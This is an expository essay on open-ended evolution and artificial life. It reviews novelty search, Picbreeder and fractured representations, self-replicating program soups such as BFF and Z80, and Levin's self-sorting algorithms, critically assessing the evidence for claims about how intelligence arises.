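In the main experiments, each robot's neural network received the distance to the nearest obstacle in six directions and a rough indication of where the exit was. The network controlled the robot's turning and speed. Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with novelty scores, with scores based on distance to the exit, and with random scores, keeping all other settings the same. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

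| Maze | Novelty | Distance to exit | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved it | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 tests on average, and the distance score needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, the distance score succeeded three times (four in a later passage of the paper), which was no better than random scores. The comparison between novelty search and the distance score is fair because both used only the robot's final position.

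The last row shows how much novelty search depended on the walls. With two of them gone, a robot could score well by driving into empty space in a slightly new direction, without learning anything about mazes. Neither method was a good choice there, with only five and two successes in 100, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Each controller was a network with only two inputs, which indicated whether each foot was touching the ground. A distance score can be deceptive because a robot that throws itself forward gets further than one that swings its legs and immediately falls over, although leg-swinging is closer to walking. For novelty search, Lehman and Stanley defined behaviour as the robot's position at each second.

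Over 50 runs of each method, the best robots travelled 4.04 metres on average with novelty search, which ignored distance, and 2.88 metres with the distance score. The best single robot from novelty search went 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the best from the other method. The advantage was smaller than in the hard maze, and the results of novelty search varied widely from run to run. Novelty search also used smaller networks, with 88 connections on average compared with 273.

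### What the experimenter still decides

Novelty search removes the goal but keeps selection. The candidates vary, offspring resemble their parents, and the more unusual candidates leave more offspring, so Lewontin's conditions hold. The selection is extrinsic because an experimenter writes the rule for measuring novelty.

The rule for what to record about a robot's behavior can contain a good deal of knowledge about the problem. Someone who wants the robot to get somewhere would naturally record where it stops. If the rule recorded only how often the robot turned left, we would have little reason to expect the robot to find the exit.

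Lehman and Stanley tested how much the choice of behaviour measure matters in the hard maze. When they recorded 200 positions along each robot's path instead of one, novelty search found the exit about as quickly as before, even though there were far more possible behaviours. When they divided the maze into only 16 squares and treated robots in the same square as identical, it took about three times as many tests. But when they recorded just the robot's distance from the exit, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. By this measure, a robot in the dead end counts the same as one on the correct route if they are equally far from the exit, so the search can miss the stepping stone. Novelty search therefore works with a wide range of measures, as long as they distinguish the stepping stones from the dead ends.

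Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better than pursuing a goal. They expect it to struggle where nothing limits the possible behaviours, as in sorting images into categories. Zare cites the maze results to argue for giving up objectives in AI altogether. The results don't support that conclusion, because novelty search used a score that people had designed, and removing two walls from the maze made it fail 95 times in 100.

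Selecting only for novelty also does not favor improvements to a solution once the search has found it. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. Selecting for novelty alone produced solutions fastest, but combining novelty with distance to the exit produced more exact ones.

Mouret and Jeff Clune later developed MAP-Elites (2015), which divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best candidate in each. In a maze, the cells could be squares of floor, and the program would keep the fastest robot to reach each square. A new robot competes only with the current holder of its square, so a robot can survive however far it is from the exit. Such methods restore selection for quality without letting one kind of candidate take over. They are a good answer to the complaint that novelty search wanders,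 although the experimenter now has to choose both a behaviour measure and a standard of quality. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, likewise found that self-copying programs solved hard problems reliably only when groups with different problems could exchange members.

Even a successful search for novelty may produce nothing interesting. Lehman and Stanley concede that their maze robots could forever go on finding slightly different places to stop. This search would be open-ended in that it always produced something new, but it would not amount to growing intelligence.

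### Picbreeder

Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes novelty as a stand-in for interestingness. In Picbreeder, an earlier project by Stanley's group, people judged interestingness themselves. Visitors to the Picbreeder website bred pictures with no overall goal. The site showed 15 images at a time, and a visitor picked one or more as parents of the next 15. Visitors could publish any image they liked, and others could continue breeding from it.

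A small neural network drew each picture by calculating each pixel's colour from its position. NEAT mutated these networks and sometimes combined two of them. Almost all possible networks of this kind draw shapeless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

The intermediate pictures often looked nothing like the final one. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trace the skull back through its ancestors. The pictures became symmetrical early on, and something like a face appeared well before anything like a skull. A visitor who wanted a skull from the start would have had no reason to choose most of these ancestors.

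Brian Woolley and Stanley tested this in 2011 by making Picbreeder images the target of an evolutionary search. Runs aimed at the skull typically still produced poor likenesses after 30,000 generations. Kumar and colleagues report that networks evolved to match a target image had more neurons and connections than the Picbreeder originals. This fits the walking experiment, in which the search with a goal produced the larger networks.

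Picbreeder doesn't show what selection can do unaided, because its visitors were intelligent. They could recognise a promising shape, and they probably kept symmetrical pictures because people find symmetry attractive. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with pictures chosen by vision-language models, which are AI systems that interpret both images and text. This search also produced a skull. But the models had learned from human pictures and writing, so human taste still influenced the selection.

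### One picture, two kinds of network

Kumar and colleagues used Picbreeder to ask whether two networks that draw the same picture can differ internally. They rearranged a Picbreeder network into ordinary layers without changing what it calculated. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but random initial connection strengths, to reproduce the picture. After 100,000 steps, the two pictures were practically identical.

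They compared the networks by drawing the output of every neuron as an image, which was possible because the input to each network is a position. These images showed how each network built up the picture. They also changed one connection strength at a time and watched what happened to the picture.

In the Picbreeder skull network, symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one connection could open the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, the two sides of the skull did not match until the final layer, and changing a connection distorted the picture in meaningless ways. In the Picbreeder apple network, changing a single connection swung the stem from side to side, whereas the trained network mixed up the stem, the body and the colours.

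Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

The comparison covers only three images, the skull, the butterfly and the apple, and the researchers judged the organisation mainly by eye. They published the effects of changing every connection, and got similar results when they used a more standard type of neuron and when they changed several connections at once. So the difference in these three cases seems real, but its cause is unclear because the Picbreeder networks differed in several ways. They had grown from smaller networks and produced many other pictures first, and people had chosen between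 them. Kumar and colleagues suspect that a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent, partly because Woolley and Stanley's networks became bloated even though they evolved.

Two studies from 2026 support the view that the difference is a matter of degree. When researchers changed the network behind the skull from the rerun with vision-language models, the image mostly still looked like a skull, but they found no single connection that neatly opened a mouth or an eye. They caution that this skull was different from the original and that its network had evolved under NEAT, so the comparison with gradient descent isn't exact.

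Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, showed that gradient descent can produce partly organised networks for the same three pictures, even with a fixed target. They repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others and retrained what was left, which in one case cut a network from 5,477 connections to 343. To measure the result, they changed each connection slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. Three other pruning methods scored zero at the same size, while theirs scored above zero on all three pictures. However, it worked best at a particular number of layers and never recovered the original Picbreeder solution.

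Internal organisation may also affect later learning. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) retrained networks on part of a picture and checked whether they still produced the rest. The Picbreeder networks forgot much less than the conventionally trained ones, provided the change suited their organisation. Lehman and Stanley also wrote the 2025 study with Kumar and Clune, so this is not an independent test.

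Applying any of this to large language models is still conjecture. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for the two. GPT-4 got both right. They accept that more data may have unified the procedures, or may only have filled the gaps while leaving them separate. They also cite studies that found collections of rules of thumb inside language models where a single method of arithmetic would have sufficed. But nobody has shown that fracture causes the main weaknesses of large models, or that training without a fixed target would remove them.

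The trained network also draws the skull perfectly well. If intelligence means being able to do things, the network's disorganized internal structure matters only when it prevents the network from handling something new. Fracture matters more under Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

### Is open-endedness essential?

Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a broader claim in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. The products are novel if they keep becoming harder to predict from what the observer knew at any earlier time, and learnable if studying more of the past products makes later ones easier to predict. Neither endless repetition nor random noise meets both conditions.

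In "Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" (2024), Edward Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman AI would have to be open-ended with respect to people, because it would keep making discoveries that we didn't expect but could learn from. They doubt that training on a fixed dataset can achieve this alone, since an observer could eventually learn everything in it. They suggest combining open-ended search with large pretrained models, which already contain much information about what people find interesting.

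The rerun of Picbreeder is a small test of that suggestion, and the skull it produced shows that such models can do some of the work of human judges. Kumar and colleagues also favour more open-ended training, but they say nobody has yet established a way to combine it with gradient descent for large models. Work by Do and colleagues is a partial reply, since they obtained some of the same internal organisation with fixed targets and pruning.

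The argument is plausible for systems that are supposed to make discoveries indefinitely. It is weaker for intelligence in general, because a person who never discovers anything new to humanity can still solve unfamiliar problems. It also doesn't show that evolution is necessary, since the definition concerns what a system produces and doesn't mention reproduction or selection. One of Hughes and colleagues' examples is AlphaGo, which surprised expert Go players with moves they could then learn from. It developed its strategies mainly through gradient descent and games against versions of itself.

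## Random program soups: self-copying that nobody wrote

Every self-copying program in Tierra and Avida descended from one that a person had written. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether such programs could arise without a human-written ancestor. They filled a computer's memory with random bytes and ran short stretches of them as programs. Most of the team worked at Google. The first author, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, has since used the results to support a general theory of life and intelligence.

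Earlier researchers had obtained very simple replicators from random beginnings. In 1990 Walter Fontana applied mathematical functions to one another at random, and the population often filled with the identity function, which returns whatever it receives and so returns itself when applied to itself. In Coreworld, a system from the same year, programs only two instructions long often took over.

### How the soup works

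The 2024 team adapted Brainfuck, a programming language with only eight commands, and called their version BFF. A BFF program is a tape of 64 bytes, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Ten of the 256 possible values are instructions. The rest do nothing when the computer reaches them, though a program can use them as data. A random tape contains 2.5 instructions on average (64 × 10/256).

A run goes like this:

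1. Fill the soup with 131,072 tapes of random bytes.
2. Pick two tapes at random and join them end to end.
3. Run the 128 bytes as a single program, starting at the first byte, until it ends or has read 8,192 characters.
4. Cut the result in the middle and return both halves to the soup, including any changes.
5. Do the same with other random pairs. One round of this is an epoch.

In most runs, each byte also has a 0.024 percent chance of changing to a random value, which the team calls background mutation. Instructions and data share the same tape, so a running program can overwrite itself or its partner. The number of tapes never changes. Programs are not scored, and a program disappears only when something overwrites it.

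### From copying a byte to copying a program

Two pointers, called heads, mark positions on the joined tape. BFF's instructions can move either head, add or subtract one from the byte under the first head, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, or repeat a stretch of code. Five symbols are enough to make a copier:

| Symbol | Effect |
|---|---|
| `[` | Begin a loop |
| `{` | Move the write head one place left |
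| `.` | Copy the byte under the read head to the write head's position |
| `>` | Move the read head one place right |
| `]` | Return to the start of the loop, unless the byte under the read head is zero |

Both heads start at byte 1. When the write head moves left from there, it wraps around to byte 128, at the far end of the partner's tape. The first pass through the loop copies byte 1 to position 128, the next copies byte 2 to position 127, and so on. After 64 passes, the partner's half contains the whole first program written backwards. If that program reads the same in both directions, the copy is exact.

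Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found a replicator of this kind in one of their soups. At four steps per byte, it needs about 256 steps to copy itself. It can overwrite any partner program with its copy, but it has to come first in the pair, because otherwise the other program runs first and may damage it.

The hard part is getting from two or three scattered instructions to a working loop. Agüera y Arcas describes the early stages in *In the Beginning, There Was Computation*, a 2024 Nautilus essay for general readers. At first, almost nothing happens when two tapes meet. Occasionally a piece of code copies an instruction elsewhere, and the copied instruction may do more copying, so active code slowly becomes more common. In one soup he followed, imperfect replicators began overwriting one another after about two million interactions, and a program that copied its whole tape appeared after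 about 5.6 million.

### How often replicators took over

The team couldn't read 131,072 tapes by eye, so they looked for signs of mass copying. They compared the soup's compressed size with the size expected from its byte frequencies alone. For random bytes, both figures are 8 bits per byte and the gap is zero. If copies of one tape fill the soup, and that tape uses 16 byte values equally often, the expected size is 4 bits per byte. But a compression program only has to store the tape once, so the gap is nearly 4 bits. A sudden rise in the gap means that copies of something have spread through the soup.

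They ran each of these experiments 1,000 times:

| Starting soup | Epochs | Background mutation | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 16,000 | 0.024% | 40% |
| Random | about 16,000 | None | about 50% |
| Random | 128 | 0.024% | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one hand-written replicator | 128 | 0.024% | 22% |

A replicator might have been present in the random starting bytes by luck, but this probably doesn't explain most takeovers, because only 3 in 1,000 of the short runs had a takeover. Some replicators must have died out before they could spread, since even the hand-written one took over only 22 percent of the time. Allowing for that, one or two soups in a hundred may have contained a replicator at or near the start, far fewer than the 40 percent that were eventually taken over.

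Mutation can't be the main cause either, because takeovers were just as common without it. In those runs, the team also fixed the sequence of pairings in advance, so no new randomness entered the soup. They concluded that replicators arose mostly through programs modifying themselves and one another.

Mutation did speed things up, and the soup could have tolerated much more of it. With a tenfold advantage and an error rate of 0.024 percent, Eigen's formula allows sequences of up to about 9,600 symbols, and a tape has only 64.

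In one run, the researchers labelled all 8 million starting bytes and followed the labels through every copy. When no replicator takes over, the number of different labels falls gradually to about 3 million. In this run it collapsed, because copies of a few bytes filled the soup. The researchers traced the labels back to a single tape, where the first replicator had appeared around epoch 2,354. That replicator could not handle zeros, and after zeros had spread for a time, a new family of replicators replaced it.

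From then on, the soup meets Lewontin's conditions. Selection is intrinsic, as in Tierra, but no one wrote the ancestor, which answers one complaint about Avida. BFF's designers still supplied an instruction that copies a byte and a rule that gives each program access to another's memory.

### Conditions for self-copying

The team's own experiments don't quite fit Agüera y Arcas's suggestion in the Nautilus essay that life arises wherever there is enough time, a source of noise and an environment that can support computation. Replicators took over without continuing noise, and none appeared in one language that can compute anything.

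That language was SUBLEQ, whose single instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place if the result is zero or less. The shortest replicator the team could write in SUBLEQ took 60 bytes. They designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but no replicator arose there either, even after billions of executions. When they put a hand-written replicator in the soup, it often took over, so replicators could survive there.

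Length is probably a large part of the reason. Five particular bytes occur at a given place once in about 10^12 random tries, but 25 particular bytes occur once in about 10^60. There are usually many ways to write a replicator, so the real odds are better, but the gap is still enormous. The SUBLEQ soup also stayed almost perfectly random. It had no equivalent of BFF's scraps of code that make other code more common, so it had no intermediate steps toward a replicator.

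Replicators appear quickly when they can be very short. The team tried a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself to the partner's tape. Replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs, and the one-byte copiers soon developed into programs that copied whole tapes. Replicators also arose in machine code for two real processors, the Zilog Z80 and the Intel 8080.

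Tesnar's informal rerun of BFF, described in *Computational Evolution*, suggests that the rules of interaction also matter. Most copying went from the first tape to the second. Tesnar thought this unfair to the second program and changed the rules so that every program got a turn in each position. Replicators still appeared after this change, but none appeared when execution started at a random point on the joined tape, or when the two programs ran in alternating steps. Tesnar is a blogger and seems to have done few runs, so these results are only suggestive.

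Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, proved that the ability to compute anything is not enough for self-replication. They constructed a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours, in which small machines move along a row of cells and can carry out any computation. Each machine marks the cells it has visited, and any other machine that reaches a marked cell stops for good. No information can pass between the machines, so none can produce a working copy of itself.

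They had to exclude cases such as dye spreading through water, so they defined self-replication as requiring a pattern that changes over time and produces any number of copies that change in the same way. They also proved that a cellular automaton can support self-replication if it can imitate every other one of the same dimension, cell by cell. This guarantees only that a replicator is possible, and a possible replicator may never appear, as the SUBLEQ case shows.

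### The team revises its explanation

In 2024 the researchers could recognise replicators only once they had spread. Five members of the same Google group (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) later published a revision based on a test that detects a replicator as soon as it appears. In *BFF*, they run the suspect program with random noise as its partner. They then pair whatever the program wrote over the noise with fresh noise, run that, and continue for five generations. They do this in nine separate lines and count how many of the 64 bytes come out consistently. If 48 or more do, the program counts as a self-replicator.

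They used this test to check whether interaction between programs is a good way to find replicators. For comparison, they generated random programs one at a time and tested each of them. They also tried making some byte values more common than others.

| Method | Programs tested per replicator found | Compared with running BFF |
|---|---|---|
| Running BFF | 5,000,000 | – |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 | 5.8 times as many |
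| Random bytes, in the proportions that BFF writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 | 2.9 times fewer |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 | 11 times fewer |
| As above, with the value 64 added to the favoured group | 94,000 | 53 times fewer |

Adding the value 64 helps because it can set the two heads exactly one tape apart, so the program doesn't have to line them up first. Knierim and colleagues describe this last method as about 25 times as efficient as BFF, but by their count of programs tested, it is 53 times as efficient. They may have divided BFF's 2.5 million interactions by this method's 94,000 programs, although each interaction produces two programs to test.

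So interaction was a rather weak way of finding replicators. It did about six times better than ordinary random sampling, but much worse than random sampling that used knowledge of which bytes were instructions. The researchers mostly used a dialect of BFF that moves the read head automatically after each copy, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the takeover times from 2024. They report very similar results in other dialects.

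Generating every program from scratch changes far more bytes than BFF does, so for a fairer comparison, the researchers also tested programs that changed gradually, at rates like those in the soup. When each byte had a 1 in 200 chance of changing per round, mutation with equally likely byte values took 950 million tests, 190 times as many as BFF. Mutation with the most favourable distribution took 1.9 million, still fewer than BFF. Interaction therefore seems to take far fewer tests than blind mutation, but more than mutation that draws on a little knowledge of the language. Turing similarly expected that an experimenter could choose better changes to his child machine than chance would.

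The revision also weakens Agüera y Arcas's earlier claim about how complexity arises. Symbiogenesis is the merging of separate organisms into one, as when an ancient cell took in the bacteria that became mitochondria. In his essay, he argued that fragments of code combine in a similar way, and that this matters far more than random mutation in producing anything new. An abstract for one of his talks, Complexity Digest's *Computing, Life, and Intelligence* (2025), states that digital life evolves through symbiogenesis rather than random mutation and selection. The show notes for another, PodRocket's *Evolution "Doesn't Need" Mutation*, list a segment on a mathematical proof that blocking symbiosis stops life.

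Knierim and colleagues tested this by blocking mergers. They defined a merger as a copy of two or more neighbouring bytes that no program had copied together before. They cancelled any interaction that produced a merger built from too many earlier ones, and restored both programs. Replicators still appeared, only somewhat more slowly under the tighter limits. Even when they forbade copying altogether, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, a replicator eventually appeared in 40 percent of runs. But with mergers blocked, replicators could not take over the soup.

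Blocking mergers therefore prevents replicators from spreading but not from arising. The effect on spreading is unsurprising, since a replicator spreads by copying long stretches of code into new places. Agüera y Arcas and his four co-authors on the revision still believe that living things make powerful use of exchanged genes, but they no longer consider BFF a good model of this.

This does not affect the 2024 observation that programs keep changing after a takeover. Agüera y Arcas reports tapes full of nested loops that ran for thousands of steps, though copying the tape needed only a few hundred. Some contained extra replicators that protected the program against damage from mutation. Like the parasites in Tierra, these changes all concern how programs get copied.

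### Giving the soup problems to solve

Cicala, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, most of them from the same Google team, added math problems to the soup. They filled it with 524,288 (2^19) random 32-byte programs in Z80 machine code, divided equally among 32 niches. Each niche had its own polynomial to calculate, such as 2*n*, *n*² + *n* or *n*³. The Z80 has no multiply instruction, so a program has to multiply by repeated addition.

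Before a program could interact with another, the system tested it on three random inputs from 0 to 15. A program that failed had a 0.3 chance of interacting, while one that passed had a chance of 1, minus a small penalty for slowness. For example, a passing program that took 50 of the 512 permitted steps had a 0.97 chance. The system never copied programs itself, so a program that solved its polynomial but couldn't copy itself would gain nothing from the extra interactions, and a replicator would eventually overwrite it.

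The first successful replicators used pairs of instructions that the researchers call Load–Push. Each pair loads two bytes and writes them to the partner's tape. These replicators have no loop, so they need a chain of pairs as long as the program itself to copy all 32 bytes, which leaves no room for anything else. As Load–Push replicators spread, the number of solved problems fell.

Replicators based on an instruction called LDIR later displaced them. LDIR copies a whole block of memory, and a replicator needs as few as four bytes to use it, which leaves 28 free for arithmetic. The number of solved problems then rose. LDIR replicators also tolerated mutation better, and they eventually took over even when there were no problems to solve, though more slowly.

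When the researchers disabled LDIR and its closest relatives except LDD, which copies a single byte at a time, the programs evolved a loop around LDD. They did so consistently only when they had problems to solve. Without problems, the change was still incomplete after ten million epochs. The need for spare room seems to have favoured a better way of copying.

When slow programs were penalised, many evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer, which saved steps but could prevent copying. A minority stopped only during the test, by checking a part of the processor that held the input during the test but always held zero during interactions. In some of these programs, the two bytes of the LDIR instruction served as part of a memory address during the test. During interactions, the program entered the same code at a different point, so the processor read the two bytes as an instruction to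 copy.

Solving harder problems depended on exchange between niches. A program's partner was usually a neighbour in its own niche, but 5 percent of the time it could come from anywhere in the population. With no exchange, the niches solved only linear problems, and with 50 percent exchange they did worse on the harder ones than with 5 percent. The researchers also ran each of the 32 problems separately with a population of 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as a niche had. These isolated populations solved at most 15 of the problems, all among the simplest. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference.

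Solutions to harder problems tended to descend from solutions to particular easier ones, and the most useful intermediate problems were not obvious. Training the whole population on *n*, then *n*², then *n*³ worked less well than following a common line of descent from the main experiment, which went from 2*n* to *n*² + *n*, then to 2*n*² + *n*, and then to a cubic. One evolved program calculates *n*² by adding up *n*² + *n* and then subtracting *n*, so *n*² + *n* was simpler to compute even though its formula is longer.

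In a further experiment with 64 niches, a 32-byte program evolved that both copies itself and calculates *n*⁶ + *n*² + *n*. It uses Horner's method, working through the nested form *n*(1 + *n*(1 + *n*⁴)), which needs only one running total.

Cicala and colleagues also tested whether self-copying helped with any of this. In a comparison system, the computer copied the programs, which left all 32 bytes of each program free for arithmetic and prevented copying mistakes.

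| Type of polynomial | Solved with evolved self-copying | Solved with built-in copying |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | about 50–60% of runs | over 96% on average |
| Cubic | 4–7% | 21–31% |

On the harder problems, populations with built-in copying clearly outperformed those that had to evolve their own. The latter reached the same solutions by a wider variety of routes, which might help in another setting but didn't here. Anyone who wants programs that solve problems would do better to supply the copying, as ordinary evolutionary algorithms do.

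The researchers also reintroduced an external goal. Solving a polynomial has no natural connection with copying, and it helped a program only because the researchers had decided that it should. They also chose 32 closely related problems, so solving one could be a step toward solving another, as in Avida, although nobody put the problems in order.

### Agüera y Arcas's theory of intelligence

A BFF replicator has no general problem-solving ability. It can copy itself over any partner, including ones none of its ancestors met, but only because it does the same thing whatever the partner is. Each of the Z80 programs calculates one polynomial. Agüera y Arcas nevertheless thinks soups like these contain the beginnings of intelligence, for reasons that don't depend on how clever the programs are.

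Agüera y Arcas's argument starts with the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out what a machine would need to build another like itself. Such a machine needs a tape of instructions, a part that builds whatever the tape describes, and a part that copies the tape for the offspring. Biologists later found that cells work this way, with DNA as the tape. Agüera y Arcas infers that reproduction requires computation. Things that copy themselves also last longer than things that don't, so he expects computation to spread wherever physics permits it.

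Agüera y Arcas next argues that an organism is more likely to survive and reproduce if it can predict its surroundings, including other organisms. The Berkman Klein Center's *What Is Intelligence?*, an announcement for a discussion of his 2025 book of that name, adds that partners in a symbiosis have to model each other. Brains do the same thing on a larger scale, and he regards them as computers. "I don't mean this metaphorically," he says in the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025).

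In *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas argues that intelligence is the same thing as prediction, rather than a side effect of solving it. According to Poggio Lab's *Interview Blaise Agüera y Arcas*, he sees one property continuing from the first self-replicating molecules to today's AI, and holds that large language models are really intelligent.

The argument that reproduction requires computation is weaker than it seems. In his essay, Agüera y Arcas holds that reproduction requires a loop that repeats until some condition is met. BFF replicators usually have one, but a Load–Push replicator is just a list of instructions that run in order. The 8080 replicators are even simpler, just the same two bytes repeated. Such crude copiers don't always give way to looping ones. He could point out that LDIR replaced Load–Push in the Z80 soups, but in the 8080 soups the two-byte copiers worked so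 well that the team never saw a looping one.

Tesnar is enthusiastic about the book but identifies a gap in its argument from life to prediction. In BFF, a program gains nothing by predicting its partner, because the best strategy is to overwrite the partner without reading it. Tesnar suggests that a better experiment would have several rounds and let programs copy themselves only if they predicted what their opponents would do. The soup experiments so far provide hardly any evidence about how prediction starts, although they do provide some about how copying starts.

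Equating intelligence with prediction also makes the definition very broad. An extremely accurate tide-forecasting program would count as intelligent even if it could do nothing else. The proposal is more plausible if it requires prediction across many unfamiliar situations, since predicting what an expert would write next in a proof takes something close to the expert's ability. But that higher standard excludes the first self-replicating molecules and everything that has come out of a soup so far.

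Even if Agüera y Arcas is right about prediction, that wouldn't mean intelligent software has to come from self-copying ancestors. He considers large language models intelligent, and they didn't emerge from a soup of self-copying programs.

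## Sorting algorithms and cellular automata: abilities that were never selected

Replicators in a soup compete as soon as they spread, so any clever behavior that emerged there would still be a product of selection. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, looks for intelligence in programs that never copy themselves or compete. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, studied sorting algorithms, the short procedures students learn for putting a list of numbers in order. They chose sorting as a model of embryos, whose organs have to end up in the right order from head to tail. They also wanted a system too simple to contain an undiscovered mechanism.

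### Numbers that sort themselves

An ordinary sorting program surveys the list and moves the numbers around. Zhang and colleagues instead gave every number its own copy of a rule and ran all the copies at once. They tried three rules, named after the standard algorithms they resemble:

- **Bubble:** swap with the left neighbour if it is larger, or with the right neighbour if it is smaller.
- **Insertion:** once everything to the left is in order, swap with the left neighbour if it is larger.
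- **Selection:** start with the far left as the target place. If the number there is larger, swap with it. If it is smaller, move the target one place to the right.

All three rules put lists of 100 numbers in order. The researchers then "broke" some of the numbers so that they no longer started any swaps. Other numbers could still push a movable broken number aside, but an immovable one stayed where it was. An error was any number smaller than the one just before it. These are average errors over 100 runs:

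| Rule | Broken numbers | One broken | Two broken | Three broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble | Movable | 0 | 0.8 | 2.64 |
| Bubble | Immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection | Movable | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Selection | Immovable | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

All three rules left fewer errors than the conventional programs. But a low count doesn't always mean a list is nearly sorted. Suppose the 4 in the list 2 5 8 9 [4] 1 3 6 7 can't move. Under the bubble rule, numbers can only swap with their neighbours, so nothing can get past the 4 and the list never changes. It has only two errors, at the 4 and the 1, although most of the large numbers are on the wrong side.

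### A detour around a broken number

Zhang and colleagues were most interested in a result they call delayed gratification, a temporary step away from a goal that leads to a gain later. The psychologist William James used this as a mark of intelligence. Two magnets separated by a piece of wood keep pressing against it, while a person would walk around it.

A list of six numbers, modelled on an example in the paper, shows how a sorting rule can do something similar. The list follows the selection rule, and the 4 cannot move.

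| Step | List | Neighbours out of order | All pairs out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 2 [4] 5 6 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 swaps with 5 | 1 2 [4] 3 6 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 swaps with 6 | 1 2 [4] 3 5 6 | 1 | 1 |

The 3 belongs in third place, but the broken 4 is there, so the 3 goes to fourth place instead. This increases the number of neighbouring pairs out of order from one to two. Swapping the 5 and the 6 then brings it back to one and leaves only the 3 and the 4 out of place.

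However, the last column, which counts every pair in the wrong order and not just neighbours, falls at each step. This is true of all three rules, because every swap moves a smaller number to the left of a larger one. So whether the list ever moves away from its goal depends on how we measure the distance. If we count all pairs, it never does, and the rule is more like James's magnets than like a person.

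The effect can also occur without an obstacle. Under the bubble rule, the 4 and the 1 in the list 3 4 1 2 may swap first, giving 3 1 4 2. This swap increases the number of neighbouring pairs out of order from one to two.

Even random wandering would include some backward steps, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether their index of delayed gratification rose when more numbers were broken. Between no broken numbers and three, it rose from 0.24 to 0.37 with the bubble rule and from 1.1 to 1.19 with the insertion rule. It showed no clear trend with the selection rule. They conclude that two of the rules backtrack more when numbers are broken. But the index compares the size of each recovery with the size of the drop before it, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean more backtracking. Most of the effect was also present before any numbers were broken.

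### Clusters that nobody programmed

In another experiment, the researchers mixed two rules in one list, assigning them to the numbers at random. The mixed lists still sorted themselves completely. At the start and the end, about half of all neighbouring pairs shared a rule, as expected by chance. During sorting, numbers with the same rule tended to cluster, although neither rule depends on which rule a neighbour follows. As a control, the researchers gave every number the same rule but one of two labels.

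| Mixture | Highest share of matching neighbours | Highest share in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The clustering is real, but comparing it with 0.5 makes it look larger than it is. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may arise because the rules work at different speeds. The selection rule needs about 1,100 swaps to sort a list, and the other two need about 2,450 to 2,480. Numbers that follow the faster rule reach their part of the list first and sit together until the slower ones catch up, so they can form groups without any attraction between them.

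### Levin's thesis and the replies to it

Zhang and colleagues conclude that basic forms of intelligence can appear in simple systems without anyone encoding them, though they accept that everything that happens in the lists follows from the rules. Following James, they define intelligence as some degree of skill in reaching goals despite obstacles. If a sorting rule meets this definition, intelligence can exist without selection, and even outside living things.

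The most obvious objection is that, although the lists never evolved, people designed these rules to sort. Zhang and colleagues started with algorithms that earlier programmers had invented and tested for this purpose. The rules also work despite broken numbers without detecting them. When a number's swap fails, the same rule continues to apply to it. Calling this competence may therefore add little to saying that the rule still works when some of its steps fail.

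An unplanned effect is evidence of competence only if it helps to achieve something. Nobody designed the clustering, as Levin can point out, but it doesn't help sort the list, and it has disappeared by the end. A car engine also gets hot without anyone having planned it, and we don't usually count the heat as one of the engine's abilities.

The podcaster Brett Hall raises another objection, which vladiim relays in the forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* Hall argues that once every number acts on its own rule, we are no longer studying the original algorithm, so we haven't discovered anything hidden in it. This objection holds for the clustering, which can only occur when different numbers follow different rules, but not for the detours, which Zhang and colleagues also found in the conventional programs.

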